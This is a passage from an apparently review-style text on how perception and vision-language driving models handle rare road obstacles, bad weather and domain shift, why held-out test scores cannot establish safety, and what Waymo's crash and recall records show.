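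ISSU, a camera dataset from 2025, gives the cleanest measurement of how much performance drops when a method is tested in a different place from where it was trained. It has its own training images, and its test images are labelled for both known classes and anomalies. Researchers can therefore train a method on either ISSU (in-domain) or Cityscapes (cross-domain) and test both versions on the same images. The test set has a static part, made up of single images, and a temporal part, taken from video. The table shows Delić and colleagues' results for road obstacles, in percent.

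| Method | Static AP, in-domain | Static AP, cross-domain | Static FPR95, in-domain | Static FPR95, cross-domain | Temporal AP, in-domain | Temporal AP, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 92.5 | 73.6 | 1.9 | 40.8 | 48.9 | 29.4 |
| UNO | 94.0 | 66.3 | 1.2 | 90.8 | 56.1 | 49.1 |
| RbA | 95.8 | 76.1 | 1.7 | 68.9 | 57.2 | 37.9 |
| PixOOD | 93.1 | 92.3 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| SAFe | 95.8 | 93.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 87.4 | 85.8 |

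When trained on local images, all five methods do about as well on ISSU's static obstacles as the leading methods do on SegmentMeIfYouCan. When trained on Cityscapes instead, UNO wrongly flags 91% of normal pixels at the threshold where it catches 95% of obstacle pixels (FPR95). On SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track, UNO's FPR95 is 0.2%, also with Cityscapes training. That near-perfect score evidently depends on the roads looking enough like those in Cityscapes.

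PixOOD and SAFe, which both keep a large pretrained backbone unchanged, lost almost no performance on road obstacles, but they lost much more in ISSU's whole-scene evaluation. On static images, SAFe's pixel AP falls from 58.8% in-domain to 32.1% with Cityscapes training, and PixOOD's falls from 20.3% to 11.4%. RbA has a higher AP than either in both settings, at 79.1% in-domain and 56.4% cross-domain, but its FPR95 rises from 3.9% to 80.7%.

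Changing the training images lowers accuracy on known classes less, until the anomaly detector is applied. On the static images, the best mIoU is 73.8% in-domain and 68.1% cross-domain, the latter from UNO. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, UNO's in-domain mIoU drops from 73.7% to 68.4%, but its cross-domain mIoU drops from 68.1% to 12.0% because false alarms on unfamiliar roads overwrite correct labels. The same happened to LIDO on DriveOSS, but less severely.

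Scores on the video part are lower for every method, even with local training. RbA's pixel AP on obstacles is 57.2% on video and 95.8% on static images. Its known-class mIoU is also lower on video, at 57.8% versus 72.9%, so the video scenes seem harder in general, not just in their obstacles. The share of anomalous pixels may also differ between the two parts, which would affect pixel AP but not mIoU.

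All of these methods process each frame separately. Video could help, because a real obstacle should stay in the same place on the road from frame to frame, while a reflection often moves or vanishes. Earlier video collections, such as Street Obstacle Sequences, with 1,129 labelled frames from 20 staged sequences, mainly test tracking. STU and DriveOSS also consist of sequences, but their first benchmarks use single scans. There is therefore little evidence so far on how many obstacles a system would still miss after observing them for a second or two.

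### Rain, fog and darkness

ComsAmy is the broadest camera test of weather among these datasets. It contains 468 photographs that Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected from the web in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*. Of these, 250 show clear weather and 218 show conditions such as rain, fog, snow, sandstorms or darkness. The photographs contain 48 types of anomaly, in settings from city streets to deserts and polar regions.

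An object counts as an anomaly if it belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, is on the road or able to move onto it, and is large or heavy enough for a collision to affect the car. Objects that meet only the first condition are void. For example, a billboard by the road is void, but a similar sign lying in the lane would count as an anomaly. This definition is more relevant to driving than RoadAnomaly21's, which also counts objects that pose no danger.

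Several leading methods did much worse on ComsAmy than on older benchmarks, and Xia and colleagues show examples in which Mask2Anomaly fails in rain and low light. Both ComsAmy and RoadAnomaly21 consist of web photographs. Anomalies cover 13% of the pixels in ComsAmy, about the same as in RoadAnomaly21, so a different chance level does not explain the drop. But ComsAmy also has more kinds of objects and landscapes, so comparing the two datasets cannot isolate the effect of weather.

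The team trained existing methods on anomalies from an image generator, blended into street scenes to match position, size and lighting, and added an anomaly score based on both the size of the logits and the entropy of the probabilities. Across ComsAmy and the older public benchmarks, these changes improved pixel AP by about 5 points and FPR95 by about 10 on average. The gains are useful but small compared with the drops on ISSU when the training roads changed.

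DriveOSS also includes bad weather, but its published scores combine all weather conditions. More than three-quarters of the anomalous points in its test scenes come from clear weather, so rain and snow can explain only a minority of any missed points. They could still cause many of the false alarms, because more than half of the test frames show weather that isn't clear.

### Which change costs most

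Moving from cameras to lidar caused the largest initial loss. RbA's AP fell from above 90% on pixels to below 1% on points, and its FPR95 rose from less than 1% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track to 100%. The much smaller share of anomalous points explains some of the fall in AP but not the rise in FPR95. This loss was also the most reversible. Within about a year of STU's publication, methods designed for lidar had cut FPR95 on the hidden test to 3.3%.

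A change of location is probably a more serious problem for deployment than a change of sensors, because a car's surroundings change far more often. On ISSU, it raised the FPR95 of two leading methods from below 2% to between 69% and 91% on the same test images. Pretrained backbones nearly removed this loss for obstacles on the road, but not for anomalies in the whole scene. Scores also drop sharply when models must separate neighbouring objects, but much of that drop comes from inexact outlines, which would not always change what a car should do. The effect of bad weather is the least certain, because no dataset here covers the same roads and objects in both clear and bad conditions.

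## Do vision-language and driving models cope better with rare objects?

The detectors that Li and colleagues ran on CODA had no label for most of its objects. Vision-language models, like open-vocabulary detectors, learn from huge numbers of images and text from the web and don't need a fixed list of labels. They join an image encoder to a language model and answer in ordinary sentences. The newer ones describe rare objects fairly well when someone marks the object. They still get many hazards in video wrong, and driving models built on similar technology often plan a path through an obstacle in the lane.

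These failures involve different abilities. A model notices an object if its answer or internal features reflect the object's presence, names the object if it identifies it correctly, and acts on it if its planned path changes enough to avoid a collision. A vehicle doesn't need to name an object, because stopping for an unidentified one is safe, but it has to notice the object and act on it.

Of the five main benchmarks for these abilities, CODA-LM and DashBench use real images, while ReactBench-AD, ExceptionDrive and CoLT-Drive insert hazards into existing driving scenes.

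### Describing CODA scenes in words

*Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces CODA-LM, which adds text to the 9,768 images of CODA2022. A model must describe everything in the scene that matters for driving, describe an object inside a red rectangle, and suggest what the driver should do. Because the rectangle shows where the object is, the second task tests whether the model can name the object but not whether it would notice it.

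GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, drafted the reference answers, and people corrected them. GPT-4V tended to leave out less conspicuous obstacles when it wrote freely, so the team made it fill in a form covering seven groups of objects.

A text-only GPT-4 compares each answer with the reference and scores it from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues first tried GPT-4V as the judge, but it agreed with people only about 70% of the time. They also had people check the final scores. The published figures are average scores multiplied by ten, so the lowest possible figure is 10, and a 60 does not mean that 60% of the answers were right. In the scene task, the judge deducts points when an answer mentions objects that are not in the reference, even if the annotators overlooked them.

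The table gives results from 2024 on the 500 test images.

| Model | Whole scene | Marked object | Driving suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 (7B) | 11.6 | 15.9 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 19.3 | 42.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 25.2 | 51.4 | 27.4 |
| InternVL-1.5 (20B) | 38.4 | 61.5 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| CODA-VLM (8B) | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 |

The figures in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters. The team fine-tuned its own model, CODA-VLM, on the other CODA-LM images. GPT-4V's lead on scenes and suggestions may partly come from its use in drafting the references. Every other model scored lower on the whole scene than on the marked object. This suggests that finding the relevant objects was harder than describing them, although the two tasks have different marking criteria.

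Newer general models have closed much of the gap on marked objects. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 67.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 65.4 for InternVL3-8B, neither of which was trained on CODA-LM, compared with 46.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For the newer models, the hardest objects are no longer those that the CODA detectors lacked labels for. Qwen2.5-VL scored 84.9 on traffic cones and 70.9 on barriers, which the 2022 detectors often had no label for, but only 54.6 on pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

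Hu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL's score to 75.4 with a small add-on that sharpens the image features and adds three likely class names to the prompt. The add-on learns those names from labelled CODA-LM examples, so the method again relies on a list of expected classes, and the gain may not carry over to objects outside that list.

### Unusual events in real video

DashBench, introduced in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), tests video models on events as well as objects. It contains 1,709 real dashcam clips in 88 corner-case categories. The clips show collisions, near misses, vehicles out of control and hazards on the road surface. They come from an accident dataset and social media and last 7.7 seconds on average.

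The team tested 25 models, giving each one 16 frames per clip and up to five prompts. In one prompt, the team asked for a detailed description without hinting at danger. In another, they asked whether anything unusual or dangerous happened and required a reason. They used a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, to grade the explanations, counting one as correct only if it matched the reference on the cause, the road users responsible and the timing. On a sample of answers, its grades closely matched human grades.

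The table gives percentages for the two closed models, the best open model, a small open model and the best of seven driving specialists. The average covers every prompt that requires a free-text answer.

| Model | Answers "yes, something is unusual" | Correct explanation | Event found without a hint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8 | 46.5 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 94.9 | 39.6 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
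| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 72.0 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 75.0 | 22.0 | 14.5 | 18.5 |
| LLaVA-OV-RS (7B, driving specialist) | – | – | 11.6 | 10.0 |

GPT-5's 97.8% is weak evidence that it detects corner cases, because every clip contains one and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. In at least 51% of the clips, GPT-5 answered "yes" and then gave a wrong explanation. However, a model that detects a crash but attributes it to the wrong car gets no credit, so the scores understate how often models detect that something is wrong.

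Manalu and colleagues show answers that ignore the hazard, invent vehicles or describe a collision as a near miss, but they do not count how often each error occurs. Sparse sampling of the video explains only a little of the problem. For 823 clips in which the event took up less than half the running time, the team drew all 16 frames from the event itself. GPT-5's average rose from 34.4% to 38.2%, and the small Qwen3-VL's from 17.8% to 18.6%.

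Extra training on driving data did not help either. All seven driving models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters, did worse than the general-purpose Qwen3-VL with 8 billion. OpenAI had released a newer model than GPT-5 by the time DashBench appeared, so 46.5% may not be the best score possible in November 2026.

### Obstacles in the vehicle's path

A vision-language-action model extends a vision-language model to produce a driving path. A world-action model starts from a network that generates video, on the theory that knowing how scenes develop is useful for driving. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language-action models and two world-action models.

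The researchers inserted a computer-generated crossing pedestrian, standing pedestrian or stationary car into real scenes from two driving datasets, NAVSIM and PhysicalAI-AV. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed. They placed the object where the recording vehicle's front bumper was 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later. These scenes are corner cases because of the object's position. Pedestrians and cars are familiar classes, and an ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

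In most of them the vehicle had room to stop. A vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a). If it would otherwise reach the object after τ seconds, the object is vτ away, so braking at once avoids a collision when

v/(2a) ≤ τ.

At 40 km/h, the highest speed in the benchmark, a car braking hard at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if the obstacle is at least 0.69 seconds away at that speed. Only the 0.5-second cases can therefore be unavoidable, and leaving out the unavoidable ones barely changed the results.

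Theodoridis and colleagues checked two plans against each inserted object, one made from the edited scene and one from the original. The gain is the share of safe plans made from the edited scenes minus the share made from the originals, so zero means that seeing the object made no difference to safety. The table gives the gain in percentage points with two seconds' notice, on the dataset closest to each model's training data.

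| Model | Kind | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Vision-language-action | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Vision-language-action | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language-action | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | Vision-language-action | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | World-action | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | World-action | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

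The best case was a standing pedestrian in front of Alpamayo 1.5, and even there 62% of the plans remained unsafe. With one second's notice, the gain in that case was only 5 points. AutoVLA often barely reacted. When a crossing pedestrian appeared, more than a third of its plans shifted by less than 5 cm on average.

### When the plan does not follow the description

The two Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan, which shows where the failure occurs. For most inserted pedestrians, the text mentioned the pedestrian and changed to an instruction to slow down or stop, but the planned path did not slow the vehicle enough. With inserted cars, part of the failure came earlier, in the reasoning text, which described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24% for Alpamayo 2.

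Theodoridis and colleagues also swapped the written reasoning between the edited and original scenes. Showing the models the object improved safety more than a written warning about an object that was not in the image. Both models still collided in most samples even with an explicit instruction to stop immediately.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 on matched pairs of simulated scenes, with and without an obstacle in the lane. A simple classifier could tell from the model's visual features whether the obstacle was there, with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.998, yet 58.1% of the model's plans ran into the obstacle. The team points out that the classifier's result shows the information is available but doesn't show that the model uses it.

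Their next experiment is better evidence that the reasoning has little influence on the path. They turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of along it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres, and in the wrong direction. By contrast, removing the record of the self-driving vehicle's own recent motion changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

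A single late plan doesn't necessarily cause a crash, because a real vehicle replans as it approaches. Cercola and colleagues tested this by simulating scenes, reconstructed from real recordings, in which the car ahead stopped. In 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s and still hit the car in 13.

The collisions stopped when the team penalized plans to travel beyond a safe stopping point. They didn't change the model's weights, so the model could already produce a braking path. However, the penalty used the exact position of the stopped car, which a vehicle on the road would have to estimate. An automatic version that estimated the position from the model's own visual features reduced unsafe plans from 65.0% to 11.7% at new sites in one simulator, but it did not transfer to the reconstructed scenes.

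### Paired scenes with a wider range of hazards

ExceptionDrive covers 21 kinds of hazard, including pedestrians who emerge from behind cover and collapsed road surfaces. Luo and colleagues used an AI image editor to add these hazards to real scenes from nuScenes, producing 3,181 pairs of scenes with and without a hazard. People checked 168 of the edited scenes and accepted 163.

All seven models tested planned paths into the marked hazard region in most edited scenes. The rate ranged from 78.1% for ST-P3, a 2022 planner without a language model, to 92.1% for DrivoR. The best planner with a language model, Impromptu VLA, had a rate of 78.9%, so web-scale training gave no visible advantage. Its plans shifted the most when the hazard appeared, by 2.2 metres on average, but often in the wrong direction or not far enough. Some marked regions are parts of a junction that the vehicle should keep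 clear, so entering one does not always mean a collision.

Luo and colleagues also asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to choose one of five strategies, such as stopping or yielding. It chose an acceptable one in 51.9% of cases. This rose to 70.7% when it was given a structured reminder about the hazard, which a second model produced from the same images. Evidently, the model could choose suitable responses to some hazards that it had failed to detect. But the second model used a list of the benchmark's own hazard types, so the gain could be smaller for an unlisted hazard.

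*CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how an object should affect driving. For example, a car may be able to pass a plastic bag with care, but not a fallen tree. The team inserted 50 types of object into 29 scenes to make 3,536 images. Half the images keep the surrounding traffic, and the other half show the same scenes without moving vehicles. A model chooses one action for speed and one for steering, such as "slow down" and "nudge left", and the pair must be one that reviewers judged acceptable.

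GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 83.0%. In the images with traffic, it answered correctly in 91.7% of cases with living things but only 64.8% of those with lifeless obstacles. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 99.7% and 13.8% on the same two groups. Slowing down is usually acceptable for an animal or a person, but a rigid obstacle may also require steering to the correct side. Choosing "slow down" from a list does not guarantee a path that slows in time, and Alpamayo produced unsafe plans for pedestrians in ReactBench-AD despite its near-perfect score on living things here.

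Large sets of real scenes are also becoming available. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) selects 20,000 driving-log clips in which something unusual made the vehicle brake, yield, stop or change lanes. These clips have no editing traces, but without matching versions that leave out the hazard, they cannot be used to isolate the hazard's effect on a model's plan.

### Ordinary and rare-case scores for the same model

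CoLT-Drive reports accuracy on ordinary driving images as well. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Ordinary driving | Inserted objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 83.0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 32.1 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 32.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL (2B) | 12.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL (2B), fine-tuned on ordinary driving | 58.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-VL (2B), with KPA | 52.8 | 60.8 |

The two columns use different scoring rules. The ordinary images have action labels from driving logs, whereas an edited image can have several acceptable answers. GPT-5.5's higher score on inserted objects therefore does not mean that it handles them better than ordinary scenes.

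Comparing versions of the same model is more informative. Fine-tuning the small Qwen3-VL on ordinary driving raised its ordinary score by 46 points and lowered its rare-object score by 18. KPA, the team's own method, avoided this loss by blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and adding small trained modules. On 75 real corner-case photographs, the fine-tuned model scored 30.7%, the original 49.3% and KPA 61.3%. Because these photographs are real, editing traces are unlikely to explain the drop, although 75 images is a small sample.

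ReactBench-AD suggests the same. Theodoridis and colleagues compared successive training stages of two models on NAVSIM's standard score, which combines safety, progress and comfort in mostly routine scenes. The gains in the table are for vehicles travelling below 20 km/h with two seconds' notice.

| Model and training stage | NAVSIM score | Gain, standing pedestrian | Gain, stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
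| ReCogDrive, language model fine-tuned on driving | 84.1 | 4.99 | 10.39 |
| ReCogDrive, after imitating human drivers | 86.5 | 1.36 | 4.88 |
| ReCogDrive, after reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.62 | 3.29 |
| SimWAM, after imitating human drivers | 90.3 | 2.10 | 6.13 |
| SimWAM, after reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 1.25 | 4.14 |

At every stage, the standard score rose while the reaction to obstacles weakened. The first two ReCogDrive versions also produce their paths differently, which may explain part of the largest drop.

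A short fine-tuning on edited scenes reversed the trend. Because nobody had driven those scenes with the obstacle present, Theodoridis and colleagues calculated a target path for each one. The vehicle follows its recorded route but brakes at

a = min{v²/(2s), 8 m/s²},

where s is the distance to a point one metre before the object. At 30 km/h with s = 10 metres, this gives 3.5 m/s². The team mixed in ordinary scenes and scenes with objects beside the path, so that the model would not learn to brake at every sign of editing.

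Retraining only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, for 276 steps, raised the average gain on ReactBench-AD from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the NAVSIM score fell from 86.2 to 86.0. The NAVSIM score is therefore nearly the same for a version that almost never reacts to an obstacle and one that often does. The gain for inserted animals, which had not appeared in the fine-tuning, rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. In a further test, which used real images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and altered only the speed reported to the model, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. Since the visual part of the model had not changed, it must already have contained much of the information needed to brake.

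## What do the results say about safety claims based on held-out test sets?

A safety argument is a structured case, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. When a developer supports one with a high score on a standard test set, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The model scores S on a held-out test set.
2. The test set represents the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.
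3. The model will therefore perform at about S in operation.
4. Performance at S is good enough, so the vehicle's perception is safe.

Corner-case results count against every step. The table pairs each one with an earlier finding.

| Step | Finding that counts against it |
|---|---|
| The model scores S | S covers only known classes. A network with an mIoU of 80.3% on Cityscapes had a pixel AP of 1.8% on the unknown objects of Fishyscapes Lost & Found. |
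| The test set represents operation | The same network's mIoU on the same classes fell to 45.5% in fog and on unfamiliar streets. |
| The model performs at S in operation | Detectors' average recall on CODA's unusual pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles was 43% lower than on held-out images. |
| S is good enough | Fine-tuning made one driving model avoid obstacles far more often, while its standard score moved by only 0.2 points. |

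Safety claims based on held-out test sets depend most on the assumption that the test set represents operation, which is also the assumption with the least support. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish the target distribution, which covers everything a vehicle could meet on the road, from the observed distribution, which covers the data that developers have collected. The assumption equates the two. Developers split the collected data into training, validation and test images, so a held-out set samples only the observed distribution. A high score on it is evidence that the model has learned general patterns instead of memorising its training images, but it is no evidence about situations missing from the whole collection. If corner cases are defined as having almost zero probability in the training data, test images from the same collection will contain almost none of them.

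Held-out tests still work well as a minimum requirement. A vehicle spends most of its time in ordinary scenes, so a low held-out score is a good reason to reject a model.

### How an average hides rare failures

mIoU ignores void pixels and objects from excluded classes, so a network can label a crate in the lane as "road" without lowering its score. Lidar benchmarks also exclude their datasets' leftover classes because, as Nekrasov and colleagues note, the objects in them vary so much. These exclusions are reasonable in a test of classification, since no listed class would be correct, but a vehicle still has to avoid the crate.

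Other failures do count but disappear in the average. If rare scenes make up a share q of the test set and every scene has equal weight, then

S = (1 − q) · S_ordinary + q · S_rare.

Li and colleagues kept 1,057 of ONCE's million scenes for CODA, or about 0.1%. A detector that missed every object in those scenes but found every object in the rest would still have 99.9% recall. In their tests, one Cascade R-CNN fell from 51.6% to 8.3%, a loss that would lower the average by less than 0.05 points. The time of year alone could shift a Cityscapes score by 3.8 points, so a 0.05-point difference would go unnoticed.

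The real share of corner cases may be higher than 0.1%. Nobody looked at the scenes that the CODA pipeline discarded, and most of the source recordings come from well-regulated urban areas, where Li and colleagues expect few corner cases. But even if the share q were ten times as large, a complete failure on rare scenes would lower the test score by only one point.

Many test sets are also so small that they may contain no such scene. At a rate of 0.1%, a random set of 1,525 images, the size of the Cityscapes test set, would contain none about 20% of the time. A random set of 500 images, the size of the Cityscapes validation set, would contain none 59% of the time.

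Averages also don't reflect how much an error matters. On RoadObstacle21, an average image has about 810,000 pixels of road, and an average obstacle has about 2,070 pixels. Suppose a network labels everything correctly except one such obstacle, which it labels as road. If those pixels counted toward the score, the IoU for road in that image would fall from 100% to 99.7%. Placing the road's edge two pixels too far out along 1,035 pixels of kerb would lower the IoU by the same amount, although that error would not cause a crash.

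Averaging over classes partly keeps good results on common classes from hiding poor results on rare ones. In mIoU over 19 classes, trains count as much as road, however few trains appear in the images. This helps only with rare objects that have their own class.

### What a high corner-case score can support

Corner-case datasets solve the problem of dilution because results on rare scenes are reported separately. But people can mistake a good score on such a dataset for proof of safety, and more easily now that the best pixel scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan are close to the maximum. When Chan and colleagues published that benchmark, they warned that people may take it for a safety guarantee, although it "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". They added that the datasets are far too small to represent every possible type of anomaly.

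Simple statistics show how little even a perfect result would prove. Suppose a detector misses each obstacle with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it misses none of n obstacles is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect run is approximately

p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. RoadObstacle21 has 388 obstacles, so a detector that found them all could still have a miss rate of up to about 0.8%, at 95% confidence. To push the limit below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss.

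However, the 388 obstacles are not independent. Chan and colleagues photographed them in only eight scenes, and a detector's success depends heavily on the road surface and light. In the extreme case, where the detector finds either all the obstacles in a scene or none of them, the dataset has eight independent samples instead of 388, and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. The correct limit is somewhere between 0.8% and 31%, and even that range applies only to roads and objects like the ones in the dataset.

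A miss rate also needs a frequency before it can support a claim about risk:

harmful misses per mile = obstacles met per mile × share missed × share of misses that cause harm.

A benchmark can estimate only the share of obstacles a model misses, but the number missed on the road also depends on how often the car meets them. At a miss rate of 0.8%, a car that meets an obstacle every 100 miles would miss one every 12,500 miles on average, while a car that meets one every 100,000 miles would miss one every 12.5 million miles. Staged scenes and web photographs cannot be used to estimate how often obstacles occur, because researchers or photographers decided which objects would appear.

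The two unstaged anomaly sequences in the lidar dataset STU came from several hours of ordinary driving, which is far too little to estimate how often a car meets an object in its lane. Nekrasov and colleagues drove no faster than 50 km/h when recording the staged sequences, so the results are weak evidence of how well a detector would perform at motorway speed.

False alarms need a limit too, since a detector can avoid every miss by flagging the whole road. By the rule of three, a detector with no false alarms on the 327 images of RoadObstacle21 could still raise them in up to 0.9% of similar images, or about one every 11 seconds at ten frames a second. A planner could ignore alarms that last a single frame, but these images aren't enough to measure how long an alarm would last. That requires long recordings of ordinary driving, which corner-case datasets exclude by design.

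Failures on these datasets support firmer conclusions than successes do. One missed crate on a realistic road disproves the claim that a detector finds every obstacle, no matter how the researchers chose the crate. The datasets are also useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same images, for instance to check that an update hasn't broken something that worked before. Neither use requires the images to represent normal driving.

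### Why a vehicle can be safer than one of its models

Li and colleagues' experiments on CODA do not establish their conclusion that truly reliable self-driving systems are probably still far from reach. They tested individual models, nearly all on single camera images, while a vehicle can also use lidar, measure the shape of the scene, follow objects over time and avoid roads it cannot handle.

How much a second sensor helps depends on whether it misses the same objects:

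P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses).

If a camera system and a lidar system each miss 10% of obstacles independently, both miss only 1%. If the lidar system misses half of the obstacles that the camera system misses, both miss 5%.

The early results on Lost and Found allow a rough check of whether two detectors miss obstacles independently. The stereo detector that Ramos and colleagues used missed 44.6% of obstacles, and their three-class network missed 26.2%. If these misses were independent, 11.7% of obstacles would have escaped both. Their combined system missed 17.2%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the combined system weighed the evidence instead of accepting every detection from either part. Still, small and distant objects are probably hard for both, so multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how often both miss the same obstacle.

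Tracking has the same limitation. Consecutive frames show nearly the same view, so a network that mistakes a crate for road in one frame will often do so in the next. A detector that misses an object in half of all frames is therefore likely to miss it in ten consecutive frames more often than the 0.1% of the time expected if the frames were independent. Adding lidar does not guarantee an independent check either, since the first networks tested on STU gave unknown objects familiar labels with high confidence.

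Limiting where and when a vehicle drives makes the test set more representative. Schmidt and colleagues note that existing automated systems depend on specific weather, road types and mapped areas. A taxi service confined to a few cities can collect its test data on the streets it serves. This should reduce the performance losses from unfamiliar roads, which were severe for several methods on ISSU. Such limits help much less with hazards such as a mattress falling off a lorry, which can happen on any street.

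Other parts of the vehicle can also reduce safety. Some driving models detect an obstacle and still plan a path through it. A perception score therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the safety of the whole vehicle, so claims about the vehicle's safety need separate evidence.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, provides the largest public record of this kind. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

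The human figure includes a correction for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which Waymo estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. For crashes in which an airbag opened, Waymo applies no correction and finds a reduction of 82%.

Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result with older data. Their study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial incidents, and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers for all such crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35%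 in San Francisco, but Waymo's rate was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

These results are strong evidence that a vehicle can be safer than average human drivers even though perception models do badly on corner cases when tested on their own. They are weaker evidence about how safely the vehicle handles corner cases, because rare events have as little effect on a total over all crashes as on a test score.

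Road debris, for example, contributed to more than 50,000 US crashes a year between 2011 and 2014, according to an estimate cited by Nekrasov and colleagues. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to Waymo. Together, these figures give roughly one debris crash per 64 million miles, or about four over the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered. Even if those cars hit debris at several times the human rate, the overall reduction would hardly change.

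Waymo's breakdown by crash type is more informative. A collision with an object in the road usually involves one vehicle, and Waymo's cars had two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 72. A serious hidden problem with obstacles is therefore unlikely on the streets in the comparison. These numbers don't include minor collisions or mistakes that don't cause a collision.

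The comparison is also limited for rare conditions, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo says the crash data are not meant to establish whether its system is "safe enough". It makes that claim in a separate safety case before releasing new software, then checks it against the crash record. IIHS says the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

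### What the recall records add

Waymo files recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These reports describe individual kinds of failure that crash totals don't show.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles, describes the clearest case of trouble with uncommon obstacles. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, without separating the two. The company had already identified this weakness when NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024, and it had updated the whole fleet by the end of that year.

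These cars had the blind spot even though they carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. A chain across a driveway is thin and probably produces few pixels and few lidar points, which would make it hard for all the sensors to detect.

An ordinary object in an unusual place can also cause trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* describes how a driverless car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024 while pulling over at low speed. "Pole" is one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, so a test for unknown objects would not have included it. The remedy updated both the software and the map. ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* reports that the recall covered the entire fleet of 672 vehicles.

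In other cases the car detected the hazard but responded badly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too deeply flooded to cross. A perception test would have counted that detection as a success. The recall affected 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's letter about it, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

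Construction zones proved harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones in spring 2026. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs marking a closed ramp. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. By June 29, every driverless car had new software meant to correct both problems.

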